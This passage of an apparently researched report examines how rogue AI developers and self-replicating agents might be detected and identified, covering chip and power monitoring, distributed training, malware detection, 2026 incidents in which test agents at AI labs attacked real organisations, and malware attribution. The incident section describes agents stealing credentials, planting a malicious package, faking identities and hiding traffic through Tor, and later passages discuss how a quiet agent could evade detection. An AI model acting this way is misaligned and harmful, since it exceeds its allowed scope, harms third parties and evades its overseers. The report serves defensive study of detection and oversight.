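Universal identity checks would close part of this gap, but they would require collecting identity documents from millions of customers with ordinary purposes. Criminals can evade the checks by using stolen identities or going to a small provider in a country without the rule. The checks would work best against people who don't expect anyone to look for them, which may well include some rogue developers, especially those who think of their project as an experiment.

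### Chips, electricity and people who might talk

Chip makers and distributors see large orders, and so do export officials if the chips need a licence. An order for eight GPUs would not interest any of them. Even large quantities are smuggled. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Sellers can also know about a purchase without knowing what the chips are for. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, reported that Megaspeed, a data-centre company with an office in Singapore, is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips. The sellers knew who Megaspeed was, but it is unclear who was using the chips.

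Electricity companies could easily notice a frontier project. Sixteen thousand GPUs and their cooling draw more than 20 megawatts, so the site needs a grid connection or its own generators. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a campaign group, used aerial thermal images to show that xAI was running 33 gas turbines at its data centre in Memphis but had applied for permits for 15. The man's 125 GPU-hours would use around 150 kilowatt-hours, about what an average American home uses in five days.

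Medium-sized projects are visible but hard to identify. In 2021 police near Birmingham raided an industrial unit that they took for a cannabis farm, partly because of the heat coming from it, and found about 100 computers mining bitcoin. A utility, or police with a drone, can tell that a building is full of busy machines, but not whether the machines are training a dangerous agent or something harmless.

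People inside a project know what it is for, so they are the best source of early warning about companies and criminal groups, though a lone individual has no staff to raise the alarm. SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks, and since November 2025 the European Commission has run a confidential channel for reporting breaches of the AI Act. Staff in a state-sheltered laboratory have much less protection and may believe in the work. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, yet Western governments grasped its scale only when Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its directors, defected in 1989, some 15 years after it began.

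Lone individuals do sometimes talk, however. Onel de Guzman's teachers knew of his thesis proposal before he released ILOVEYOU, but apparently alerted nobody else. ChaosGPT's maker publicised the agent. People who want customers have to advertise. In mid-2023 someone offered WormGPT, a chatbot for writing scam emails and malware, on a hacking forum. A security company wrote about it in July, and the sellers shut it down in August after press attention. Security companies and police regularly read such forums, but someone who plans to use an agent alone has no need to advertise it there.

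Downloading a popular open-weight model is routine, and the hosting site can't monitor what happens to the copy afterwards. Uploads are scanned automatically, mostly for conventional malware, but even these scans can fail. In May 2026, a Hugging Face repository impersonating OpenAI delivered password-stealing software to Windows computers. It became the site's top trending model within 18 hours, with about 244,000 downloads, before the security company HiddenLayer exposed it, according to *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter on Hugging Face* (Martinez, 2026). Scanners are supposed to catch this familiar kind of malware, and it is much harder to tell from a file whether a set of weights will make a dangerous agent.

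Developers who run their agents on a commercial model are easier to detect, because the company that hosts the model can read their requests. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published in November 2025, Anthropic reported that it had noticed suspicious use of Claude in mid-September. It concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using the model to attack about 30 organisations, and banned the accounts over the following ten days. Monitoring by the host is probably the strongest way to detect an attack before or while it happens, but anyone can avoid it by running an open-weight model on their own hardware.

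### Large training runs that are hidden or spread out

A rogue company or state laboratory might want to train its own frontier model in secret. In discussing an international slowdown, *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos". This is a fair comparison if the laboratory already has a large data centre, since an outsider can't readily tell a forbidden run from a permitted one in the same building. Secrecy is harder if the laboratory has to build the data centre first. The research group Epoch AI, for example, tracks the construction of large AI data centres from satellite images and public permits.

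Training has usually required one big site because the GPUs exchange updates after every step, over very fast connections. Newer methods reduce this traffic. In DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their changes. The researchers reported about 500 times less communication. Prime Intellect used a related method to train INTELLECT-1 on machines on three continents. Much larger runs look possible for those with the money. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Sevilla and Troynikov (2025) judged it feasible to spread a 10-gigawatt run over about two dozen sites.

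Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish training runs that one organisation divides among its own clusters from those that use hardware contributed by members of a community. Either arrangement could make a run harder to detect and shut down. A developer could also divide the work so that each supplier sees only a part below the reporting threshold, much as money launderers split up deposits. Kryś and colleagues still consider export controls useful, because a divided run needs advanced chips too.

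A run of 10^25 operations takes about 7 million GPU-hours wherever the GPUs are, so a thousand GPUs would be busy for more than nine months. Dividing the job among twenty suppliers makes each order less conspicuous, but it also leaves invoices at twenty companies, whose employees might notice something. A community project has to recruit its members, usually in public. For now, the need for secrecy probably limits the size of a hidden project more than the technology does, although the limit will rise as the methods improve.

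*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) identifies six largely independent ways states could check each other, including security features in the chips, monitoring devices attached to them, staff interviews and whistleblower programmes. Engineers have yet to build or properly test much of the hardware. The proposals also concern projects with thousands of high-end chips, so even a complete, working system would not find the man in Manchester.

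### How people notice malware

Once a system is loose, outsiders can detect it, and security companies have decades of practice at detecting malicious software. The crudest signal is that a victim's computer stops working, as happened with the Morris worm. Antivirus programs on many millions of machines report suspicious files to their makers, who can see when the same file turns up in several countries on the same morning. Researchers also run honeypots, which are decoy machines with no real users, so anyone who tries to enter one is almost certainly an attacker. Network operators look for odd traffic, such as thousands of computers contacting an address that nobody had used the week before.

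Fast-spreading malware is easy to notice. In 2003 the Slammer worm infected most of the vulnerable machines on the internet in about ten minutes. It spread so fast that networks collapsed, which alerted administrators, but that speed also left no time for anyone to stop it.

A new threat can show up in monitoring data weeks before people recognise it. Antonakakis and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, reconstructed the growth of a botnet made of cameras, routers and similar devices. Part of their evidence came from a large block of unused internet addresses, where any incoming traffic is suspicious. Mirai's first scans reached those addresses on August 1, 2016, and it infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours. The first public report came on August 31.

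Quiet intrusions last longer still. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, reported in *M-Trends 2025* that the median time from an intruder's arrival to discovery was 11 days in the cases it investigated in 2024, down from 416 days in 2011. Part of the improvement comes from extortion, because criminals who want a ransom have to announce themselves. The median was 5 days when the attackers told the victim and 26 days when another outsider did. In 57% of cases, the victim first heard of the break-in from someone else.

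Those figures cover only attacks that victims eventually found and hired Mandiant to investigate, so they leave out any that are still running. Bilge and Dumitraş (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, partly avoided this problem by searching old records from 11 million computers for attacks that used weaknesses before the software's makers or the public knew of them. These attacks lasted 312 days on average before the weakness became public. The SolarWinds intrusion, in which Russian intelligence tampered with updates to widely used network software, ran from March 2020 until December, when a security company discovered that it had been breached.

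An AI agent that spreads by breaking into computers would set off many of the same alarms. It might set off more, since a capable model needs powerful processors, and owners of hijacked GPU servers tend to notice a sudden slowdown or a large bill. (Small models that could run on household devices would be harder to notice.) But antivirus programs recognise malware partly by comparing it with earlier samples, which works badly against an agent that keeps changing its attacks, like Guan and colleagues' worm.

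### The laboratory incidents of 2026

Until the summer of 2026, nobody had much evidence of how quickly people would notice autonomous agents attacking real organisations. Then OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) all disclosed that agents in their cybersecurity tests had carried out such attacks.

OpenAI had several chances to notice. Besides the warnings in late May and on July 5, a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27. According to OpenAI's technical report, the responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and saw that agents were passing messages through a shared internal service, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. The tests resumed on July 7 after a short interruption. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) dates the agents' first action against Hugging Face to July 9 and their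 last to July 13, after Hugging Face's security team had cut their network access.

Hugging Face found and stopped the intrusion in about four and a half days, over a weekend, without help from OpenAI. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to an AI model that sorts security alerts, which connected several weak signals. The company then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would have taken people days. The commercial models it tried first refused the work because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it switched to an open-weight model on its own machines. By July 16 the company had told the police and knew that an autonomous agent had carried out the attack, but it didn't know which model the agent used or whose it was.

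OpenAI read the disclosure and contacted Hugging Face on July 17, as a customer worried about its own data. The company was finally alerted on July 19 by its agents' activity inside its own network. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials and that its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI machine. This was 11 days after the first action against Hugging Face and 55 days after agents had first reached the internet. Later that month, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had used accounts on four other services. Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were pressing OpenAI for a fuller account, and the company published one on August 26.

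OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to start looking for similar cases on July 23, and by the next day it had found three, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The agents had broken into the systems of three organisations. They were supposed to be working in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside testing company, had left the connection open. In all, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs, six of which were involved in the incidents. The earliest incidents dated from April, about three months earlier, and neither of the two victims Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything.

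In one of the three cases, an outsider did react quickly. An agent published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of programs, and PyPI's automatic defences removed it after about an hour. By then 15 real systems had downloaded and run it, including one at a security company whose scanner installs new packages to check them. The agent obtained that company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems. PyPI removed the package without anyone learning that an AI agent at Anthropic's testing partner had made it.

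The UK institute was faster. Its agents had internet access by design, and some began targeting real people and organisations on July 25. On the morning of July 28 the security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff shut everything down within an hour of the alert, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Detection took three days because the monitoring was general network security, not designed to watch the agents. Staff later found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities to persuade the maintainer of a free software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and a member of the public who suspected the code examined it safely in isolation.

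AISI published its findings on August 4. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed another case the same day, found by Irregular, in which an OpenAI model broke into a real website that had the same name as a fictional company in the test. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* points out that detection took at least several days in every case, and sometimes weeks or months.

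### Without the logs and the confession

All three organisations kept detailed records of what their agents did, searched them and published the results. A rogue developer would do none of this. (Whether the incidents were crimes depends on intent, which none of the three appears to have had.) If the same attacks had come from someone who kept quiet, Hugging Face would still have stopped the intrusion in under a week, since it did that alone. PyPI would still have removed the package, and the maintainer would still have refused the code. But Hugging Face would have filed a police report and still not known whose agent had attacked it, and at least two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into might never have found out.

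Defenders were thus fairly good at noticing conspicuous attacks on well-run platforms, but poor at noticing simple attacks elsewhere. Anthropic's models got in with basic methods, such as guessing weak passwords, and organisations with weak passwords are unlikely to have good monitoring. A replicator that needed only somewhere to run would have good reason to target those organisations.

The incidents may make detection look easier than it would be against a rogue developer. Nobody had told these agents to stay hidden, and OpenAI's were so active that they brought down an internal service. The agents in these incidents were also working on test problems, so they had no reason to stay in a victim's systems once they had what they needed. Someone who instructed an agent to act slowly and quietly could expect it to go undetected for longer, perhaps as long as the intrusions that Bilge and Dumitraş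 found in old records.

Other differences favour the defenders. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was an unreleased prototype with a lot of compute. An individual with a modified open-weight model and a few rented GPUs would probably make more mistakes and attempt less at once. AI also helped Hugging Face find and understand the attack, and more companies will have such tools by the time a rogue developer tries something similar. The agent that AISI caught drew attention partly because it tried to disguise its traffic with Tor, which few programs in a research laboratory have a legitimate reason to use.

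Neither set of considerations has much bearing on an agent that doesn't attack anyone. If it rents servers with money it has earned lawfully, no victim will complain, and the hosting company will see a customer who pays on time. The company might notice dozens of new accounts behaving identically, or payments from a suspicious source, but only if it was looking. Such an agent could copy itself for months before doing anything that an antivirus company, a honeypot or a bank would register as an attack.

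## How are malware authors identified, and how often?

Investigators usually identify malware authors through the people around them and the accounts they use, and seldom through the malware itself. Of the 20 famous worms and botnets in the table below, police, prosecutors or journalists have publicly named an author or main operator for 11, and courts have convicted someone in seven of those cases. Across all cybercrime, probably well below 1% of incidents lead to an arrest.

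### What each kind of evidence can prove

In the hypothetical case of the bookkeeper who opened a false invoice, investigators seized the command server of a password-stealing botnet. To convict its operator, they would still have to link the server to an online account and the account to a real person. They would also have to show that this person was using the account at the time and knew what the botnet was doing.

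A seized botnet server can hold a list of infected computers, copies of the operator's orders and login records. These can prove what the botnet did and which alias controlled it, but they often reveal little about the person behind the alias. The operator may have logged in through another rented computer and may have given the hosting company false details.

Accounts with legitimate companies can reveal more. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) describes a man who ran a service for knocking websites offline and used Cloudflare, a company that shields websites from attack. The investigation that led to his arrest in 2018 began with his Cloudflare account, which was linked to his Google account.

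Investigators may map malware's servers thoroughly and still not learn who runs them. In June 2026 Microsoft and Europol, the EU's police agency, acted against more than 200 command servers behind the malware programs Amadey, which installs other malware on infected computers, and StealC, which steals passwords. Microsoft could identify the people it was suing only as John Does 1 to 5 in its notice to them, *Amadey-StealC* (2026).

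Reused accounts and names can connect an alias to its owner's earlier online activity. Investigators of Gameover Zeus, a botnet that emptied company bank accounts, learned of an email address its administrator used. They traced it to one of the gang's servers and to Russian social media accounts in the name of Evgeniy Bogachev. A match like this suggests one person controlled both accounts. It is weaker evidence of who wrote the program, and it can mislead investigators if an account is shared or stolen.

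Payments can lead investigators to a person or a machine. Bitcoin records every transfer in a public ledger, so investigators can follow a ransom from one address to the next. The addresses carry no names, but an exchange that converts bitcoin into ordinary money usually knows its customers, and a court can order it to identify one. Vu and colleagues describe how a payment from a Bitcoin address in the old server logs of Hansa, an illegal online market, revealed that the server had moved to Lithuania. Payment records show who profited, but an author who sold a program years ago may receive none of the later profits.

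Comparing code can show that two programs are related. Days after WannaCry spread in May 2017, a Google researcher noticed that an early version shared code with malware from a North Korean group. This pointed investigators towards the group but couldn't show which member wrote it. Criminals also copy each other's code, especially after a leak, so two programs can share thousands of lines and have different authors. Some malware authors imitate other groups to mislead investigators. The malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics contained false signs of North Korean origin, and US prosecutors later charged Russian military officers with the attack.

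Police who get inside a criminal group can read its messages and see who writes code, who attacks victims and who takes the money. The FBI once ran the servers of DarkMarket, a criminal forum, from its offices in Pittsburgh. Infiltration is probably the best way to prove what each member did. But members often know each other only by aliases, so police may still need to trace an account or a payment to identify them.

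An informant who knows the author can supply the real name immediately. Police then have to check the story, because the informant may be mistaken, hold a grudge or be involved in the crime.

### Sasser: a tip within a week

The Sasser worm appeared at the end of April 2004 and made Windows computers shut down and restart repeatedly. Unlike ILOVEYOU, it could infect an unprotected machine without anyone opening an attachment.

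Microsoft had set up a $5 million fund the previous November to reward people who helped catch virus writers. Within days of Sasser's release, people in Germany offered the company's investigators information about the author and asked whether they might qualify for a reward. Microsoft (2004) said it told them it would consider paying up to $250,000 if the information led to an arrest and conviction. The informants then gave what they knew to Microsoft and the German authorities.

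Microsoft and the police checked the information through technical analysis, with help from the FBI. On May 7, a week after the Sasser worm's release, German police arrested Sven Jaschan, an 18-year-old student. The investigation also linked him to Netsky, an email worm with 28 versions. According to DW's *Sasser Creator Charged with Computer Sabotage* (2004), he told officials that he wrote Netsky to remove two other pieces of malware from infected computers, then modified it to make Sasser.

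Prosecutors heard from 143 victims, who claimed €130,000 in total, but believed the real damage was in the millions because many victims never report it. Jaschan confessed fully on the first day of his trial, according to DW's *Sasser Worm Maker Gets Light Sentence*. In July 2005 the court gave him a suspended sentence of one year and nine months, with 30 hours of community service. Microsoft (2005) announced that two informants shared the $250,000 reward.

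Tech Monitor thought the arrest would not have happened without the reward programme, and the informants asked whether they were eligible for a reward, which supports that view. Otherwise, the programme has a poor record. Microsoft publicly offered $250,000 for information on who wrote Blaster, Sobig and Mydoom, and later on who was behind Conficker and Rustock, but it has not announced a payment for any of them. It had not advertised a reward for Sasser in particular when the informants came forward.

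A reward can work only if somebody who knows the author is willing to betray them and is eligible for the money. According to iTnews' *Microsoft rewards Sasser informants*, Microsoft pays only informants who had no part in the crime, though RCPmag's *Sasser Saga Ends With Conviction of German Teen* (2005) mentioned questions about how involved the Sasser informants had been. If a rogue developer works alone and tells nobody, there is nobody to inform on them for a reward.

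### Naming a group and convicting a person

Security companies generally attribute attacks to groups and invent names for them. When they find the same tools, servers and habits in several attacks, they conclude that the same people were probably responsible. This kind of attribution is good enough for a company deciding how to defend itself. A government may also use it, along with secret intelligence, to blame another state.

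To convict someone in the United States, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that this particular person committed the crime, though they need only probable cause to bring charges. The US government publicly blamed North Korea for WannaCry seven months after the attack. The government took another nine months to announce charges against a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok. Prosecutors relied heavily on email and social media accounts that they said connected him with the attackers. No court has tested that evidence, because he has never stood trial.

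Prosecutors can sometimes convict a malware developer without proving who wrote the malware. *Conti Hacker Who Built Malware and Attacked Victims Gets Four-Year Sentence* (Paganini, 2026) describes Oleksii Lytvynenko as a developer for the Conti ransomware group. (Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays.) Conti had more than 1,000 victims, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Ukrainian National Sentenced to Four Years in Prison for Wire Fraud Conspiracy* (2026). Lytvynenko went to prison in September 2026 for conspiracy to commit wire fraud. A conspiracy charge requires proof that the defendant joined the scheme. Messages and payments can provide that proof even if nobody can tell which lines of code the defendant wrote.

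The people who write, run and use the same malware can face quite different outcomes. In September 2026 a court in Zurich sentenced a Ukrainian man to 12 years and nine months after finding that he was the lead developer of three kinds of ransomware, including Nefilim. Cluley reports in *Ukrainian ransomware developer jailed for nearly 13 years* that the authorities have not named him. A month later an American court sentenced Artem Stryzhak, who had used Nefilim to attack companies, to 70 months. Greig (2026) reports in *Nefilim, Hive ransomware operator given five-year-plus sentence after guilty plea* that a third man, an alleged Nefilim administrator whom US prosecutors have charged, has evaded capture.

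### LockBit: a name without a trial

LockBit's developers rented their ransomware to other criminals, known as affiliates, who carried out the attacks. The group's leader, who used the alias LockBitSupp, bragged that nobody would ever identify him and once offered $10 million to anyone who could.

In February 2024 the UK's National Crime Agency announced that it had infiltrated LockBit's network and taken control of its services. Investigators obtained records of more than 7,000 attacks that affiliates had prepared since June 2022. They also took over the website where LockBit published stolen data and put up a countdown clock under the question "Who is LockbitSupp?", but they gave no name when the clock ran out.

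On May 7, US prosecutors named Dmitry Khoroshev, a 31-year-old Russian from Voronezh, and charged him on 26 counts. The United States, Britain and Australia imposed sanctions on him. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian National with Developing and Operating LockBit Ransomware*, prosecutors alleged that he had designed and run LockBit since 2019 and usually took 20% of each ransom, for a total of at least $100 million. They also alleged that after the February operation he had contacted law enforcement and offered his services in exchange for the identities of his competitors. The State Department offered up to $10 million for information leading to his arrest.

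LockBitSupp denied being the man the authorities had identified. According to Krebs on Security (2024), he told the journalist Brian Krebs "It's not me" and asked what logic connected him with "this poor guy". The authorities had not explained how they made the connection.

In a second article, Krebs on Security (2024) tried to reconstruct the link between Khoroshev and LockBitSupp from public records, leaked databases and the contact details in the US sanctions notice. Krebs followed reused email addresses and a reused password from Khoroshev's registered businesses to criminal forum accounts belonging to someone who had sold custom malware in the early 2010s and disappeared in 2016. LockBitSupp's alleged previous alias first appeared in 2019, and Krebs found no obvious link between it and the older accounts. He concluded from the records that Khoroshev had a long career in malware, but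 that they did not prove he was LockBitSupp.

A security researcher, Jon DiMaggio, reached the same name separately. He had spent months talking to LockBitSupp, but his breakthrough was an anonymous tip about an email address, according to TechSpot. In *Ransomware Diaries Volume 5*, DiMaggio asked readers to check his findings before acting on them. His work gives the official account some support, but perhaps not independently, since nobody has said who sent the tip or how that person knew.

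The agencies may have kept the evidence for the missing step secret. The sanctions notice listed one cryptocurrency address, and experts told Krebs that they saw no obvious clue connecting it with Khoroshev. Investigators who had spent months inside LockBit's systems probably had many more addresses. Three governments named Khoroshev after infiltrating the group, so he is probably LockBitSupp, but prosecutors haven't had to prove it to a jury.

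An arrest can provide evidence that an outside investigation lacks. Israeli police arrested another alleged LockBit developer, Rostislav Panev, in August 2024. According to US prosecutors, his computer held login details for a private store of LockBit's source code, and he admitted to writing code for the group. They said they had also traced regular cryptocurrency payments to him. Investigators have no access to Khoroshev's computers.

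The National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned* reported that LockBit had 194 affiliates up to February 2024, of whom 119 had negotiated with victims. By the time US prosecutors charged Khoroshev, LockBit's leader, they had publicly charged only five affiliates, about 3% of the 194, three of them before the February operation against LockBit.

### Can programming style identify an author?

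Programmers make many small choices that do not change what a program does, such as how to name things or break up a task. Researchers have tried to identify programmers by these choices. The best-known study, *De-anonymizing Programmers via Code Stylometry* (Caliskan-Islam, Harang and colleagues, 2015), used solutions from Google Code Jam, an international contest. Thousands of people solve the same problems in the contest, so differences between their solutions tend to reflect the programmer.

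Their software measured the words and spacing in each solution and drew up a syntax tree, a diagram of how the program's statements fit inside one another. It then trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees whose most common prediction becomes the answer. Eight files per programmer, averaging 70 lines each, were enough for training. The software then predicted who had written files it had not seen.

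The method was right 98% of the time with 250 programmers and about 93% of the time with 1,600. Random guessing among 1,600 would succeed less than 0.1% of the time. Of the 928 most useful measurements, 44% concerned the program's structure and only 1% its layout, so the results did not depend on trivial habits such as using tabs or spaces. Skilled programmers were easier to identify than less skilled ones, and code for hard problems was easier to attribute than code for simple ones, which is encouraging for anyone investigating sophisticated malware.

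These were mostly closed-world tests, in which the true author is always among the candidates. In an investigation, the author may be someone the police have never heard of. Style is also much better for testing a short list of suspects than for finding a stranger, because comparing more people produces more false matches. Suppose a test wrongly matches an innocent programmer once in every 1,000 comparisons. If investigators compared a piece of malware with the work of a million programmers, they would get about 1,000 false matches and at most one true one. If they already had five suspects from other evidence, the chance of falsely matching any of them would be at most 0.5%.

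Caliskan-Islam and colleagues said plainly that they had not studied real forensic cases. Later researchers made the tests harder in several ways:

| Type of code | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled programs | 100 and 600 programmers | 96% and 83% correct |
| Fragments from shared projects | 106 programmers, one fragment at a time | about 73% correct |
| Short solutions to standard exercises in C++ | 142 programmers | 64% correct |
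| Code written by AI models | which of five models wrote it | up to 95.4% correct |

Compiled programs matter most for malware, because victims usually find only the compiled version. Compiling turns a program into machine instructions and normally strips out names, comments and layout. The figures for these programs come from Caliskan and colleagues' *When Coding Style Survives Compilation* (2015). The result for shared projects comes from Dauber and colleagues' *Git Blame Who?*, which also found that combining many fragments from one account greatly raised accuracy. Criminal groups share code too, so a single file may be the work of several people.

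Dipongkor, Yao and Moran (2025), in *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models*, tested newer AI methods on 12,000 pieces of code by 463 developers. The methods did badly when different people had solved a problem in the same way, and pieces shorter than about 200 tokens contained too little information about style. In one collection, they reported 94% accuracy for C# programs and 64% for C++, and attributed the gap to greater variety in style. Part of the gap is surely because the collection had only four C# authors but 142 C++ authors. They also found that deliberate changes to code could still fool the software, although most of the newer methods resisted this better than an older one.

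Horváth, Pietriková and Spinellis (2026) reviewed 47 studies in *Bridging Behavioral Biometrics and Source Code Stylometry* and found that the field still relies heavily on closed-world tests and a few collections of code. They also cite an earlier survey on malware, which pointed out that researchers often can't be sure who wrote a sample, so they can't tell whether the software named the right author. The survey also noted that many studies treat a whole group as one author.

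AI-written code may have little of the user's own style, but it retains traces of the model. The 95.4% figure, for programs in C, comes from *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025). *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (2025) also found that individual models leave recognisable patterns. Millions of people may use the same model, so identifying it is useful mainly if its provider keeps records. Police could then ask the company which customers had requested similar code. No company would have those records if the developer ran an open-weight model on their own computer.

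### How AI helps investigators

AI has already sped up part of this work. The action against Amadey and StealC in June 2026 was part of Operation Endgame, a continuing series of international police operations against malware. Microsoft's investigators examined the malware by asking Copilot, the company's AI assistant, questions in plain English. According to Microsoft's *Scaling cybercrime disruption through innovation and AI* (2026), this cut the time for some tasks from hours or days to minutes. In a technical report on the operation, Microsoft (2026) describes building an AI agent to analyse the malware files.

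The analysis showed that Amadey and StealC relied on the same infrastructure, although different criminals had developed them. Microsoft's lawyers could therefore treat both as part of one conspiracy under an American law against organised crime, and target both sets of servers together. Poireault (2026) reports in *Operation Endgame Takes Down StealC and Amadey Infostealers* that several security companies also supplied evidence, including server addresses and encryption keys.

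AI made it faster to connect programs and servers, but the defendants were still unidentified. It could help more with identification if investigators have a lot of text, such as a seized chat archive in several languages. A model can translate the messages and pick out passing references to a birthday, a home town or an old alias. A person still has to check these leads, because a model that connects thousands of accounts will connect some wrongly. AI also can't obtain a customer record that a foreign company refuses to hand over.

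### Twenty famous worms and botnets

Each worm or botnet in the table either infected at least 100,000 computers, by at least one published estimate, or disrupted much of the internet at the time. Far more than 20 would qualify. The selection favours well-known cases from across the period and includes Amadey as a current one. "Named" means that police, prosecutors or journalists publicly identified an author or main operator who later confessed, faced charges or was convicted. The time runs from the malware's first appearance to that naming or an arrest, whichever came first.

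| Malware | Named? | Time taken | Arrested or tried? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | Yes | 3 days | Yes | Probation |
| Melissa, 1999 | Yes | 6 days | Yes | 20 months in prison |
| ILOVEYOU, 2000 | Yes | About a week | Not tried | Prosecutors dropped the charges |
| Code Red, 2001 | No | – | No | Unsolved |
| Slammer, 2003 | No | – | No | Unsolved |
| Blaster, 2003 | No | – | No | Original unsolved; author of a variant jailed |
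| Sobig, 2003 | No | – | No | Unsolved |
| Mydoom, 2004 | No | – | No | Unsolved |
| Sasser, 2004 | Yes | 1 week | Yes | Suspended sentence |
| Rustock, 2006 | No | – | No | Unsolved |
| Qakbot, 2008 | Alleged | 17 years | No | Charged in 2025 |
| Conficker, 2008 | No | – | No | Nobody charged with writing it |
| Mariposa, 2008 | Yes | Under 2 years | Yes | Author jailed for 4 years 10 months |
| Bredolab, 2009 | Yes | Under 2 years | Yes | 4 years in prison |
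| SpyEye, 2009 | Yes | Nearly 4 years | Yes | Author jailed for 9½ years |
| Stuxnet, 2010 | No | – | No | Press reports blame the US and Israel; nobody charged |
| Gameover Zeus, 2011 | Alleged | Nearly 3 years | No | Charged in 2014 |
| Mirai, 2016 | Yes | Under 6 months | Yes | Three men pleaded guilty; probation |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Alleged | 16 months | No | Charged in 2018 |
| Amadey, 2018 | No | – | No | Microsoft sued unnamed people in 2026 |

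Eleven of the 20 cases (55%) led to a named suspect, and seven (35%) led to a conviction. Three of the other four named suspects are in countries that have not handed them over, and the fourth is Onel de Guzman, who wrote ILOVEYOU. These percentages are rough, because replacing three of the cases could move the share with a named suspect to as low as 40% or as high as 70%.

Investigators now take longer to identify malware authors, but it is less clear whether their success rate has changed. For malware released up to 2004, they named four authors out of nine, each within about a week. For later malware, they named seven out of 11, but the fastest case took more than five months. In 2005, InformationWeek's *Informants Reap Rewards For Sasser Conviction* warned that worm writers would become harder to catch as professional criminals replaced amateurs. That was right about the time needed,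 although professionals who run a business for years also have more chances to make a mistake. If a replicator spread in hours, identifying its author five months later would be too late to prevent the first wave of damage.

The 55% overstates how often investigators identify malware authors in general. Large outbreaks have thousands of victims and attract the FBI, foreign police and the best security researchers, whereas a small firm that reports one infected computer may get only a reference number. Arrests also make malware famous, because trials give journalists names and motives to report. People therefore remember Sasser and Mirai better than many unsolved botnets of similar size. AV-TEST, a German testing institute, registers about 450,000 new malicious or unwanted programs every day. Most are automatically generated variants, but there are still far more distinct families than named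 authors.

Reports of sentences can give the same impression. In August 2026, shortly before the Conti and Zurich sentences, an American court sentenced the developer of the Ransom Cartel ransomware to 16 years (Antipov, 2026, *Сбежал из Испании, но не доехал до дома*). Three such sentences within two months show that police can catch serious developers, but the reports don't include how many others police were still looking for.

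However, the operators of the biggest botnets may be harder to catch than an ordinary criminal who buys a ready-made program, because they are often unusually skilled and some work for governments. The extra police attention that big botnets attract probably outweighs this, but nobody has good enough data to be sure.

### How much cybercrime leads to an arrest?

The best-known estimate dates from 2018, when the American think tank Third Way published *To Catch a Hacker*. Third Way found about three enforcement actions for every 1,000 cyber incidents that victims reported in the United States, or 0.3%. After allowing for unreported incidents, it suggested that the real rate might be closer to 0.05%.

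The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report* for 2020 wrongly described the lower figure as the likelihood that authorities detect and prosecute cybercriminals. Third Way counted incidents, and one criminal can be responsible for a huge number of them. If each attack counts as a separate incident, the conviction of the teenager in *R v Mudd* adds one success and 1.7 million incidents to the calculation.

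A prolific offender can face a serious risk of arrest even if the arrest rate per attack is low. Suppose that ten of 100 criminals carry out 1,000 attacks each, the other 90 carry out one each, and police arrest five of the busiest ten. That is five arrests for 10,090 attacks, a rate of 0.05%, but police have arrested 5% of the criminals, and those five carried out about half of the attacks.

The denominator also includes online fraud, extortion and failed deliveries, which victims report along with malware, and it may count the same attack several times if several victims complain. Other victims report nothing, as German prosecutors suspected in the Sasser case. American arrest figures can leave out suspects whom foreign police have caught. Investigations can also take many years, so dividing one year's arrests by the same year's incidents mixes old cases with new ones. Congress recognised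 part of this problem in the Better Cybercrime Metrics Act of 2022, which required the Justice Department to improve how it classifies and counts such crimes.

Newer figures are also low. Complaints to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center rose from about 300,000 in 2016 to 860,000 in 2024, so enforcement would have had to nearly triple to keep pace. In England and Wales, the official crime survey has usually estimated between 700,000 and 1.8 million computer-misuse offences a year since 2017, while there have typically been fewer than 100 prosecutions a year under the Computer Misuse Act, or less than one for every 7,000 offences. This ratio exaggerates the failure too, because the survey includes minor infections that nobody would expect police to investigate, and prosecutors charge some hackers under fraud law instead.

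The LockBit records avoid some of these problems because they count people. By May 2024, three months after police seized the group's servers, prosecutors had publicly charged five of its 194 affiliates. That is nearly 3%, roughly ten times Third Way's figure for reported incidents, but still low given that police had the servers. Investigators may have identified others without announcing it.

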